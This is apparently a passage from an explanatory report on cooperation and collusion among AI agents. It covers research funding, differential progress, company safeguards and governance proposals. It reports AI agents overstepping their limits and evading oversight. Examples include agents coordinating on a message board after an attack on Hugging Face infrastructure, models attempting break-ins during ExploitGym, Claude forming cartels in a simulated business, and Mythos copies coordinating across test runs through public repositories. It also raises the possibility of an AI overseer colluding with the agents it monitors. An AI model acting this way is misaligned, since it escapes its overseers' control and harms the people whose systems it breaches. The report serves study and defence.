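| Helping people deliberate | Finding policies that a community accepts | Manipulating the people taking part |

The agents on the message board are an example of the third row. After one of them accidentally impersonated another, they adopted digital signatures, and at least 19 agents sent a total of 429 signed messages. A similar system could protect people whose agents trade with strangers, but here it helped a group that its developer would have wanted to break up. This is a problem for the foundation's joint $10 million fund, which will pay for research on ways to establish identity. Whether such a system favours good cooperation depends on who may join it and whether people can read the messages sent through it.

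The Cooperative AI Foundation applies differential progress mainly through its choice of projects. According to its *Research Grants 2025*, the foundation is much less likely to value work on agents that all share one goal, because it thinks the most important failures occur when agents have different objectives. It also avoids research that companies would probably pay for anyway. This should direct money away from the kind of training that OpenAI believes contributed to the message board. Its grants have ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median of about £150,000.

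It also funds work on the harmful side of cooperation. Caltech's notice of the same call lists collusion among the research areas. The Cooperative AI Foundation has given Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor to develop measures of AI systems' ability to coerce. Some of the abilities she will study also make promises more credible. In *Coordination and accountability*, the Foresight Institute, another funder, invites work on large-scale collaboration but warns that systems that make cooperation easier can also make collusion and manipulation easier.

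So far, little evidence shows that research can separate the two. The Cooperative AI Foundation itself lists how far this is possible among the questions it wants researchers to answer. A direct test would be to train a model with a method meant to improve cooperation, then compare how often it and an otherwise identical model reach deals that benefit both sides, and how often each helps other agents deceive a monitor.

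Differential progress improves the balance between good and bad uses, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular advance is worth making. Suppose the method raises the share of successful deals from 50% to 70% and the rate of collusion from 5% to 6%. If one case of collusion does 100 times as much harm as one deal does good, and the two kinds of opportunity are equally common, the added harm is five times the added benefit, even though the beneficial skill improved much more.

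It may be easier to separate the good uses of a skill from the bad ones than to separate the skill itself. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products. This suggests that how a company deploys a model can greatly change what the model does with its abilities. However, the experiments were preliminary and measured attempted break-ins rather than collusion. With tens of thousands of agents running, a hundredfold reduction could still leave a few that try, and any one of them could start a message board.

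### Company measures and public rules

OpenAI does not plan to stop its agents from communicating, because it considers communication useful for large tasks. It is expanding its training and tests for situations with several agents, so that the agents are harder to mislead through unverified channels. It is also drawing up rules for which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Such a rule might have led staff to stop the test on 27 June.

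OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to the training and testing of its leading models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It is developing tools to shut down whole groups of tests quickly, and has tightened the limits on what agents can reach over the network from inside a test. These limits don't rely on one AI system to report honestly on another, so they would still offer some protection if an AI overseer colluded with the agents it was monitoring.

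AI companies still do little testing of groups of agents. Anderson found only two evaluations involving several agents in the documents that developers publish with new models: some basic tests of Claude Opus 5, and the simulated business in which Claude formed cartels. Companies other than OpenAI also need such tests. During a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs.

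Public rules had begun to address groups of agents before the attack. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (2025), by Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz of the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of interactions between agents. They write that the code clarifies what providers in the EU must do to reduce these risks throughout a system's life, and ties these commitments to the EU's binding AI Act. European standards bodies are working on standards to replace the code by 2027.

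Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz consider the code only a beginning. They propose registers of AI models, unique identifiers for AI systems and central reporting of incidents, drawing on the rules for ships, which broadcast their identity and position. An identifier might have helped Hugging Face trace the attack sooner, since OpenAI did not inform it until nine days after the agents first got in. But agents that falsify their own records might also remove or forge an identifier. Rules would also have to cover unreleased models to prevent a similar attack, because the model behind this one was an internal prototype.
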